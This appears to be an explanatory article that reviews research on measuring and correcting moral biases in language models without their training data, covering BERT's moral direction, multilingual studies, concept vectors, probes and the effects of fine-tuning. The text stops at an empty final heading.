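# Correcting moral biases in pretrained language models without the training data

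## What does it mean to correct a moral bias without the training data?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text. It also learns grammar, facts, and norms, because the people who wrote the text approved of some actions and condemned others. Some of what it learns is one-sided or contradictory. Researchers who try to correct this usually do not have the text the model learned from, so they work with the model's answers, its internal numbers, or a small dataset of their own.

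*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to compute a moral score for any short phrase from BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. The score runs from -1 for things one should not do to 1 for things one should. "Eating meat" scored -0.6, the same as "stealing". The team also asked 234 people in ten countries whether one should eat meat. Their answers came to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that everybody said yes and -1 that everybody said no, so about nine in ten said yes. A smaller group of 29 students in Darmstadt, Germany, split evenly and scored 0.0. The scales for BERT and for people share little more than their end points (for BERT, the team set "killing people" at -1), so the size of the gap is only approximate. Still, BERT's score is clearly lower than either group's, and anyone who wants to correct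 it has to decide first whether the right value is 0.8, 0.0 or something else.

### What is inside the model

Developers train a language model in two stages, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe for readers outside computer science. In pretraining, the model processes text from books, articles and websites, and at each point it predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word. The training procedure then nudges the model's weights, which in modern models number in the billions, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Nobody labels the text. In symbols, the model computes

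$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta),$$

the probability of each possible token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which can continue a text but has had no training in following instructions. Fine-tuning supplies that: developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, often written or rated by people. Most models that the public uses have gone through both stages, so a norm may have entered at either one, and a lean in the finished model may be weak or absent in the base model.

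BERT is an older variant that fills in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. It learned from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

Inside such a model, every token first becomes an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. One can picture the list as a point in a space where related words lie close together. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list, along with those of surrounding tokens, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. For a single token, and leaving its neighbours out of the notation, layer $\ell$ turns $h_\ell$ into

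$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g_\ell(h_\ell).$$

This running sum $h$ is the residual stream. It is part of the model's activations, which are all the numbers the model computes while processing an input. The model computes new activations for each input but keeps the same weights, so changing an activation affects one run, while changing a weight affects every later run.

Averaging or otherwise pooling the final lists for a sentence gives a single embedding $u$. To compute a moral score from these embeddings, Schramowski and colleagues looked for a moral direction $m$, a line in the embedding space along which approved and disapproved actions separate. A phrase's score is its position along that line, $u \cdot m$.

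### Three findings under one name

Researchers use "moral bias" for findings that have little in common. The meat example is a case of a model presenting one group's norms as general. Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT, given its sources, may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of the 21st century. Showing this kind of bias requires a population to compare the model with, and the choice of population can reverse the result. BERT and the Darmstadt students both scored "having a gun to defend myself" at -0.7, while the international sample scored it at 0.0, so moving BERT to the international figure would move it away from the students. The international sample is also limited, since the team recruited it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and about nine in ten participants lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada.

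A second line of work tests whether models' moral judgments match people's. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung et al., 2025) compares models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. It found, among other things, that the models had a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act. The standard here is how a stated sample of people answered the same questions. Agreement with people does not settle whose norms a model reflects or what is right. A model could match Americans perfectly and still present American norms as everyone's, and because people have an omission bias too, it would keep one as strong as theirs.

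Incoherence in a model's moral judgments can be detected without a sample of human judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas shifted when the labels of the two options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". No moral theory makes the answer depend on these labels. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, apply the same kind of standard to omission bias. In one of their scenarios, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In one version, the friend is waiting for instructions and the model is asked whether he should go ahead. In the other, he is about to act and the model is asked whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers reflect a preference for doing nothing rather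 than a stable view about whether to put the deer down.

A model passes this test if it favours euthanasia in both versions or opposes it in both, so the test can expose a fault without showing which answer is better. Its target also differs from that of the human comparison, since the ideal rate of double "no" answers is zero, whatever people do. A low rate may hide the opposite fault. Of the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the fewest double "no" answers, in 6% of scenarios, but the most double "yes" answers, in 23%. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes a related point about cognitive biases in general.

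All this makes "removing" a bias a misleading phrase. One can remove something quite literally from BERT, by subtracting from each embedding its component along the moral direction:

$$u' = u - (u \cdot m)\,m.$$

With $m$ of length 1, the new score $u' \cdot m$ is zero for every phrase, so neither "eating meat" nor "killing people" counts as wrong by this measure any longer. Scoring everything zero is itself a standard, but presumably one that nobody wants. People who ask for a bias to be removed want some verdicts to change and others to stay, and they need a standard for deciding which. It could be the answers of a population, logical consistency, or a set of norms that they have chosen and are prepared to defend.

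Many researchers describe whose outlook a model resembles using Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed from 2004 onwards. It sorts moral judgement into five concerns, which *Religion and Morality* summarises as principles: harming others is wrong (care); people should not take more than they deserve (fairness); the community comes before selfish interests (loyalty); one should respect elders and tradition (authority); and immoral acts can desecrate the body (sanctity, or purity). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how relevant various considerations are to their judgements and how far they agree with various moral statements, then scores them on each concern. Researchers now give its items to language models, and some look for the foundations inside the models; *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*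 (2026) reviews this work. The main objection to the theory is that the foundations may not be distinct. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) counted about nine meanings of "purity" in the literature, found no good evidence of a distinct mental mechanism behind it, and concluded that perceptions of harm underlie it, though they advocate a rival theory based on harm. The questionnaire's original data also fitted the theory poorly. *Remapping the foundations of morality* reports that, in a sample of 34,476 people, five factors fitted the answers better than the alternatives did but scored only 0.824 on an index where the usual threshold is 0.95. A revised version, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality, fits much better. Ye and colleagues raise a further doubt about giving psychological tests to models: a concept such as loyalty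 may not mean the same thing in a model's answers as in a person's. The five scores are therefore useful for describing how a model answers, but are weaker evidence about how its judgements arise.

### Why not correct the text?

If the norms came from the text, the natural remedy is to change the text and train again. Researchers could filter out objectionable passages or rebalance what remains. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) describes a common way of rebalancing, in which researchers swap "he" for "she", or "church" for "mosque", and train the model on the altered sentences.

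Correcting a moral bias by editing the original training corpus is seldom possible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the party holding a model's training data is typically the company that made the model, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data. Even with a public corpus, somebody would have to work out which passages push "eating meat" towards the don'ts. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words of publicly available text, and later models learned from far more. Quite possibly no passage condemns eating meat outright, and the score comes from the words that tend to appear near "meat". Editing the corpus also doesn't change an existing model until somebody repeats the pretraining, which is by far the largest computation in making most models.

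Without the training data, a researcher cannot filter the original text, rebalance it, or trace a verdict back to the passages behind it. They can still train the model on other text. Meade and colleagues rebalanced sentences from English Wikipedia and used them in an extra phase of training on finished models. A researcher with access to a model's weights can do the same with any text they have.

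### What each level of access allows

Which of the remaining remedies a person can try depends on how much of the model they can access. Auditors classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a limited view of activations or token probabilities as grey-box. In *AI Forensics*, grey-box access means access to material such as server logs and system prompts, and full white-box access includes the training data, which is missing here. It is simpler to list what the person has, and each row below adds to the rows above it.

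| What the person has | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Ask and reword questions, compare verdicts, change the prompt, filter the answers | Anyone with an account |
| Token probabilities | Measure how strongly a model leans to "yes" or "no" without drawing many sample answers | Users of some closed models; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Activations | Look for a moral direction; steer the model by editing activations, where the access allows changes as well as reading | Anyone running an open-weight model; the owner of a closed one |
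| Weights | Fine-tune on new data, or edit the weights directly | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model; the owner of a closed one |
| Weights plus the earlier pretrained version | Find out what fine-tuning changed; replace a layer's activations with those of the earlier version (layer patching) | As above, if the developer published both versions |

Part of the last row doesn't require access to the full weights. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the token probabilities of a base model with those of its fine-tuned version to infer what the tuning was for. However, some providers return only the most probable tokens, perhaps five, so the lists from the two models may hardly overlap.

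Outsiders who study a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private, are mostly limited to the top rows of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, even though those evaluators have an arrangement with the company. In 2021, Schramowski and colleagues could use GPT-3 only through a service that took text in and gave text out, so they could not compute a moral direction for it and asked it yes-or-no questions instead.

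Even the second row is unreliable for closed models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quoted an error message that "logprobs" (the logarithms of token probabilities) "are not supported with reasoning models". Another user reported getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. On Google's forum, a user in the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. An outsider who objects to such a model's moral verdicts can reword the prompt or filter the answer, but mostly has to leave any other correction to the company.

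## Can a model's moral norms be read from its sentence embeddings?

To correct a norm in a model, one first has to find out what the norm is. The language models of 2019 were poor at answering questions, so researchers in Darmstadt measured how close a question's embedding was to the embeddings of two opposite answers. If "Should I murder people?" was closer to "No, you should not" than to "Yes, you should", they counted that as disapproval.

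The idea goes back to the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure attitudes that people may be unable or unwilling to state. A person sorts words into categories as fast as possible, and the psychologist infers the attitude from the reaction times. Most people, for instance, are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words than to pair insects with them. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan carried the test over to word embeddings. In place of reaction times they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A word $w$ gets the score

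$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{avg}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{avg}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b),$$

where, in the case that matters here, $A$ is a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones.

In 2019 Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, in *The Moral Choice Machine*, extended this from words to sentences. They scored about 20,000 verbs with the formula above and kept the 50 highest as "Dos" and the 50 lowest as "Don'ts". Then they put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and computed embeddings for the question $q$, the positive answer $a$ and the negative answer $b$ with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns whole sentences into embeddings. The verb's moral bias is the average over the ten questions of

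$$\cos(a, q) - \cos(b, q).$$

"Smile" scored 0.348, "murder" -0.515 and "harm" -0.730. The Dos averaged -0.007 and the Don'ts -0.369, so the method separated the two groups, although the boundary was near -0.2 instead of zero. The sentence scores correlated with the word scores at $r = 0.73$, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Jentzsch and colleagues compared the scores with ratings of how pleasant words are, not with people's moral judgements. They also used verbs chosen for being extreme, which tends to raise a correlation. The Dos include "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee", and the Don'ts include "suppurate". "Rot", at -0.551, scored lower than "murder". The team's outside check was a sentiment dictionary, which also rates how positive or negative a word is. The method had probably found a scale of pleasantness,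 on which morally bad actions score low along with other unpleasant things.

### From answers to a direction

Comparing questions with answers also restricts the input to phrases that fit the template. Schramowski and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier method, dropped the answers and looked for a direction in the embedding space itself. They took the idea from work on gender, in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had subtracted the embeddings of paired words from each other and looked for the direction that the differences shared. Moral actions do not come in neat pairs, so the Darmstadt team used a list of verbs. Their method, which they call MoralDirection, has five steps:

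1. They chose 64 verbs. Some are plainly good ("thank", "comfort"), some plainly bad ("murder", "slander"), and some neutral without a context ("eat", "go"). The good and bad ones came from the Moral Choice Machine.
2. They put each verb into the same ten question templates as before.
3. They computed an embedding for each question with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce useful sentence embeddings, and averaged the ten. Each verb $i$ now had one embedding $x_i$.
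4. They ran a principal component analysis on the 64 embeddings. This finds the direction of length 1 along which the points spread out most around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$m = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big( (x_i - \bar{x}) \cdot v \big)^2.$$

5. For any new phrase with embedding $u$, they computed $u \cdot m$ and divided it by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "killing people".

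The analysis finds whatever differs most among the 64 embeddings, using no human ratings and a formula with no term for morality. The questions are identical apart from the verb, and the team had picked verbs that differ in how good or bad they are, so they had reason to expect this to be the largest difference. The analysis also doesn't determine which end of the line is good. In *BERT has a Moral Compass* (2019), an early version of the study, negative values stood for approved actions.

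The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs. This is the largest share of any single component, but the paper incorrectly calls it the majority. The other directions seem to carry little information about moral norms, since the second and third components correlated with human judgements at 0.03 and -0.01. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained 12.11% of the variation and the second 7.86%, and the team found no clear single direction.

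### Agreement with people

To test the scores, the team used the yes-or-no answers of the 29 students and 234 online participants. The 117 questions included bare verbs ("Should I kill?") and verbs with a context ("Should I kill time?"). Context changed the students' answers significantly, so a method that looked at the verb alone would fail. MoralDirection's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online sample's at 0.79. Some individual actions, with all scores running from -1 to 1:

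| Action | BERT | Students | Online sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.7 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.6 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | -0.7 | -0.7 | 0.0 |
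| Having a gun to hunt animals | -0.6 | -0.1 | -0.4 |

The method does best on "killing time". Although "killing" pushes the score strongly towards the bad end, the method rates the phrase as good, as both groups of people did. It also scores "helping a thief" below zero, although "helping" scores well above it. But it rates "eating meat" as almost as bad as "eating humans", a view that no group in the study held. BERT's score for the gun for self-defence agrees with the students' rating, but its score for the hunting gun is lower than either group's.

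The score for "helping old people" is harder to explain as some community's norm. Nearly everyone approved of it, yet adding "old people" to "helping" lowered the score from 0.5 to 0.1. It is hard to imagine a community that writes disapprovingly of helping the elderly, so this looks like a measurement error. The score for "eating meat" could be the same kind of error or reflect a leaning BERT learned from its texts. These call for different remedies, and the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

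Correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 are compatible with many such misses. In the published table of examples, the online sample scored ten actions at 0.8 or 0.9, and BERT's scores for those ten range from -0.6 to 0.8. Much of the correlation presumably comes from separating broadly approved actions from broadly condemned ones, with less agreement within each group. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so $r$ would stay the same if every BERT score dropped by 0.3. The correlations therefore support using the method to sort phrases roughly, but not to decide whether a particular verdict needs correcting.

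The team also tested MoralDirection on text written by others. ETHICS, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, contains pairs of similar statements, one acceptable and one not. In one pair, the speaker fires a gun at a paper target in the acceptable statement and at a person in the other. MoralDirection scored the acceptable statement higher in 84.16% of 966 pairs, where guessing would get half. This is stronger evidence than the user studies that the direction generalises, because many questions in those studies reuse the verbs that defined it. The team later used the score to filter text that another model generated.

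### What the verbs and the tuning contribute

To test how much of the result came from BERT and how much from their choice of verbs, the researchers repeated the procedure three times with 64 verbs drawn at random from the thousand most common in English. The first component then explained only 14% to 15% of the variation. It correlated moderately with the students' answers for two of the lists (0.64 and 0.60) and not at all for the third (-0.01). By contrast, when the researchers used a new list of Dos and Don'ts that shared no verbs with the original, the new direction agreed with the old one at 0.92.

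So the exact verbs matter little as long as they are clearly good and bad, but a researcher has to supply that contrast. The two moderate results suggest that the difference between good and bad is among the larger differences between the embeddings of ordinary verbs, large enough to appear sometimes even when nobody has selected verbs for it.

The sentence embeddings raise a more serious doubt, because the norms Schramowski and colleagues found may come from BERT's pretraining, from later fine-tuning, or from both. Pretraining teaches BERT to fill in blanks, which does not guarantee that the average of its token embeddings summarises a sentence well. Sentence-BERT, the model they measured, was trained further on labelled pairs of sentences.

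Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) give the best evidence on this in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They machine-translated the verbs and questions into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, and applied the method to two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and to one single-language model for each language, including an English BERT. They first used plain averages of the token embeddings, then tuned XLM-R and the single-language models themselves and repeated the test. The numbers are correlations with the answers of the 234 online participants.

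| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, plain average | 0.65 | -0.10 | 0.12 | -0.18 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, plain average | -0.30 | -0.07 | -0.03 | -0.14 | 0.10 |
| Single-language models, plain average | -0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R after tuning | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models after tuning | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

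Without the tuning, three of the fifteen correlations are above 0.6 and most are near zero, whereas all ten with it lie between 0.74 and 0.86. For the English BERT, the tuning raised the correlation from -0.13 to 0.86.

The tuning data was MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The training pulls the embeddings of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. One pass took about 36 minutes for a single-language model. The labels don't mark right and wrong, so the tuning probably didn't teach the models a whole set of norms. More plausibly, the embeddings already distinguished good actions from bad ones, but along a direction with less variation than others, so a method that keeps only the largest component misses it. The Chinese model's 0.70 without any tuning is consistent with this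 explanation but doesn't prove it, because learning which sentences contradict each other could also help to separate "one should" from "one should not".

Direct evidence also shows that tuning can change what the method measures. Hämmerl and colleagues tested a ready-made multilingual Sentence-BERT that had been trained to give translated sentences nearly the same embeddings as their English originals. Its scores in any two of the five languages correlated at 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 for the team's own version, which they tuned without aligning translations. The ready-made model's scores matched each other across languages more closely than any model's scores matched people's judgments, and the team concluded that the training had more or less removed cultural differences from it. A study that used this model to measure Czech or Arabic norms would mostly measure English ones.

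### Longer sentences and other countries

Both user studies used phrases of a few words. To test ordinary sentences, Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles in English, German and Czech. For each combination of models, they inspected the 500 translated pairs whose scores differed most. Most of the differences were due to mistakes, though they had expected that some might be cultural.

Many of these errors come from single words. The English models gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of the words "like you", while the German version got a negative score. XLM-R scored the German "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at 0.65, perhaps because *Gift* looks like the English word for a present, and "Ich erwürg dich!" ("I'll strangle you!") at 0.90. In Czech, it scored "You're a murderer!" at 0.38 and rated any sentence with the word for "crowbar" as very positive. The researchers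 picked these pairs because the scores disagreed strongly, so the examples show what kinds of error occur but not how often. They also suggest another explanation for the ETHICS result. When the sentences in a pair differ by "paper target" and "a person", a method that reacts to individual words can often choose correctly without representing what happened.

Negation was also a problem, as Schramowski and colleagues had already noted for BERT. When Hämmerl and colleagues gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, they had to remove "not" and "never" from statements and reverse the sign of the score. For example, "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being". Statements that condemn something bad still scored negative, which implied disagreement with the condemnation, because the bad thing's name dominated the score. The team reworded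 several of these as well, again reversing the sign. "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal" became a claim that it is one of the best things.

Even after this, no model's pattern across the five foundations matched the average answers of people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China. The models' patterns varied by language, but not in the way the countries' answers did. The questionnaire has two items meant to catch inattentive respondents. One states that it is better to do good than to do bad, and the models' scores for it ranged from -0.55 to slightly positive.

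This result is weaker evidence about culture than it might seem. Most of the human samples came from universities and leaned left, and in the three Western countries people differed more within a country than the countries differed from each other. The questionnaire is also a poor fit for the method. People rate how much someone's emotional suffering matters to their judgement, but a moral direction can only place the sentence "Someone suffered emotionally" between good and bad, and a very low score is not quite the same as caring a lot about suffering. The models' failure on the catch item is more damaging, because that item requires no knowledge of any culture.

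### What newer models have added

MoralDirection dates from a time when people could not simply prompt a model for moral judgments, though that was already changing in 2021. When GPT-3 was given two example answers, its yes-or-no verdicts matched those from the user study in 86.48% of cases, against 53.98% for guessing. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) prompted a range of current models to rate sentences from morally wrong to morally virtuous. Ratings from the models in their main results correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.99. The test was easy, with 17 actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, but no score from a sentence embedding had correlated as closely with people's ratings.

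Researchers still look for moral directions, now in the residual stream of models that generate text. They can use labelled examples to define the direction instead of hoping that it will be the largest component. Cho and colleagues took 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones, recorded the activation $h_\ell$ at the last token in layer $\ell$, and subtracted the averages:

$$d_\ell = \operatorname{avg}_{\text{good}} h_\ell - \operatorname{avg}_{\text{bad}} h_\ell.$$

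Positions along this line correlated significantly with human ratings of 464 other scenarios, but not with unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. The procedure needs no separate tuning for sentence embeddings, which removes one of the doubts about the older method.

The team then tested whether the moral line was separate from other kinds of "good", such as good grammar. They wrote each of the 17 actions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings for morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05). In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the sentences' positions on the moral line correlated with their positions on a grammar line, built the same way, at 0.75 in the layer with the most overlap. Immoral content made a sentence look ungrammatical to the model, but bad grammar did not make an action look immoral. When asked to rate grammar from -10 to 10,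 the model gave the faultless sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" -3.77, while people gave it 8.22.

Base models showed the same overlap as their instruction-tuned versions, so at least part of it comes from pretraining. It also appeared in embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families, which are modern relatives of the 2019 sentence encoders. Large closed models did not mix up morality and grammar in their answers, though several rated objects as less valuable when the sentence described wrongdoing.

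*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) makes an even closer comparison, between moral approval and approval of other conduct. The team wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words. Some pairs concern morality (comforting or mocking a crying child), and others concern etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or the use of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The team then examined 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models.

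The direction from worse to better was similar whether the researchers computed it from moral or non-moral pairs, with cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.94. In each model, they also found ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that strongly influenced moral verdicts. These heads had about the same share of the influence on non-moral pairs, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

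Liga and colleagues tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the benchmark on which MoralDirection had scored 84.16%. Disabling the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's scores for acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, while disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%. The model therefore separates acceptable from unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS partly with heads that it also uses to judge bad manners and careless camping. This makes it more likely that the older moral direction also measured approval in general, as the Moral Choice Machine's results for "picnic" and "suppurate" had suggested, although nobody has run this comparison on BERT.

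The study also found the same reliance on lexical cues in sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network finds by learning to rewrite activations as sums of a few parts. The features that seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a moral phrase, and barely responded to moral phrases without that word.

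The models still seem able to distinguish morality from manners. When Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase with "is a matter of", after a few examples, the models favoured the same standard as the human raters in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing that information had only a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, the lean towards the better phrase in a moral pair shrank by 2% to 11%. A single line may also be too coarse to capture differences within morality, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports separable directions for the different foundations, and in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) six such directions overlapped but remained distinct.

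## Where do current models represent moral norms?

Schramowski and colleagues scored BERT's norms along a single direction. If a current model also represents all moral norms along one direction, editing that direction will change how the model rates both theft and eating meat. If it has separate directions for harm, cheating, disloyalty and impurity, a narrower correction may be possible. Researchers have found evidence for both arrangements in the residual stream, and they disagree partly because they construct the directions differently.

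### How researchers find a concept in the activations

The simplest tool is a concept vector, a difference of average activations like the one that Cho and colleagues computed for good and bad actions. It works for any property, given a set of texts $A$ that have it and a comparison set $B$ that lacks it:

$$v_\ell = \frac{\operatorname{avg}_{A} h_\ell - \operatorname{avg}_{B} h_\ell}{\lVert \operatorname{avg}_{A} h_\ell - \operatorname{avg}_{B} h_\ell \rVert}.$$

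The division gives the vector a length of 1, and a new text's score is again its position along the line, $v_\ell \cdot h_\ell$.

Anything the two sets have in common cancels out, so the choice of $B$ matters as much as the choice of $A$. Three recent studies each report a direction for care, but they compute it from different contrasts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu and colleagues) subtracts breaches of convention from acts of cruelty. *The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts uncaring acts from caring ones. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Orion Reblitz-Richardson) contrasts sentences about care or harm with neutral sentences on the same topic. A story about bullying should therefore score high on Yu's and Reblitz-Richardson's directions and low on Hu's.

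A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, it computes

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labelled examples come out right, and the researcher then checks the probe on new ones. The weights $w$ are also a direction, but not quite the same one. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both kinds for six foundations (the usual five plus liberty), the cosine similarity between a probe's direction and the corresponding difference of means was about 0.7. The differences of means also resembled each other more. In the first layer their average pairwise similarity was 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes. The same model can thus look more or less as if it had a single moral axis,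 depending on the tool.

Both tools require the researcher to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind the features that Liga and colleagues examined, doesn't. It learns without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are fixed directions, called features, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. Training allows only a few features to be active at once. The autoencoder that Yu and colleagues used for one version of Llama-3.1 8B has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active on any token. People work out afterwards what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is most active.

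### Five foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used GPT-5 mini to expand a published set of one-sentence moral vignettes to over 200 for each moral foundation. In a typical care vignette, a girl smirks at a stranger who has dropped a phone. Experts reviewed the new vignettes, and 39 participants rated the behavior in them about as wrong as the behavior in the originals. The team then used the vignettes to compute a concept vector for each foundation at each layer.

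To test whether the vectors also work on ordinary writing, the team used them to score Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation, and compared these with non-moral posts. None of the posts had been used to build the vectors. In all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, the labelled posts tended to score higher in at least one layer. The gap, measured as a standardised Wasserstein distance, ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. This is the average distance the scores of one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other, in units of the spread within a group.

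These gaps are modest. A more intuitive measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the team reports only that all 35 combinations exceeded 0.55. The median was 0.61 for authority, the best foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the worst. Qwen2.5 7B, the best model, averaged 0.66, so its vectors ranked the labelled post higher about two times in three. These scores show that the vectors pick up something, but they are far too low for classifying individual posts.

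The procedure also favours positive results. For each combination, the team reported the layer with the largest gap, after excluding every layer where the labelled posts scored lower than the others. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, this excluded about a third of the layers. With some 30 layers to choose from, even a weak vector has a good chance of succeeding in at least one, so the size of the gaps is more informative than the count of 35 out of 35. The test was still hard, however, because the team built the vectors from tidy, invented sentences and applied them without adjustment to messy posts.

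Care posts are also easier to tell from non-moral posts than from fairness posts. Among the foundations, loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was well separated from the others in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. These results look more like three groups than five: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. That is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions", at least if the team means five dimensions.

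The grouping also doesn't match Moral Foundations Theory, which puts care with fairness and the other three together. Reblitz-Richardson didn't find the theory's two groups in three small OLMo models either, but care tended to pair with sanctity in those models, which Yu and colleagues did not find. That study's significance test was weak because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the $p$-value could not fall below 0.10.

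### What fine-tuning changes

The base models already separate the foundations to some extent, so pretraining must have produced at least part of the structure. Yu and colleagues then compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version.

| Model | Change in separation after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Care up by 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
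| Mistral 7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five foundations down, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3 30B | Smaller changes, mostly down |

The team measured each change at the layer where the base model had separated the posts best. This choice favours the base model, so some decline would appear even if fine-tuning had only moved the information to another layer. Llama and Mistral showed gains despite this.

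Fine-tuning also made some directions more consistent. The team called a layer reversed if the labelled posts scored lower there than the non-moral ones. In Llama-3.1, the share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model. The other model families changed much less. When someone edits a base model's activations, a vector that points the wrong way at some layers could push the model away from the norm it is meant to strengthen.

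The same kind of training sharpened the representation of care in one model family and blurred it in another, so no general rule for correcting models follows from these results. A vector tested on one model has to be recomputed and retested on the next.

### From foundations to features

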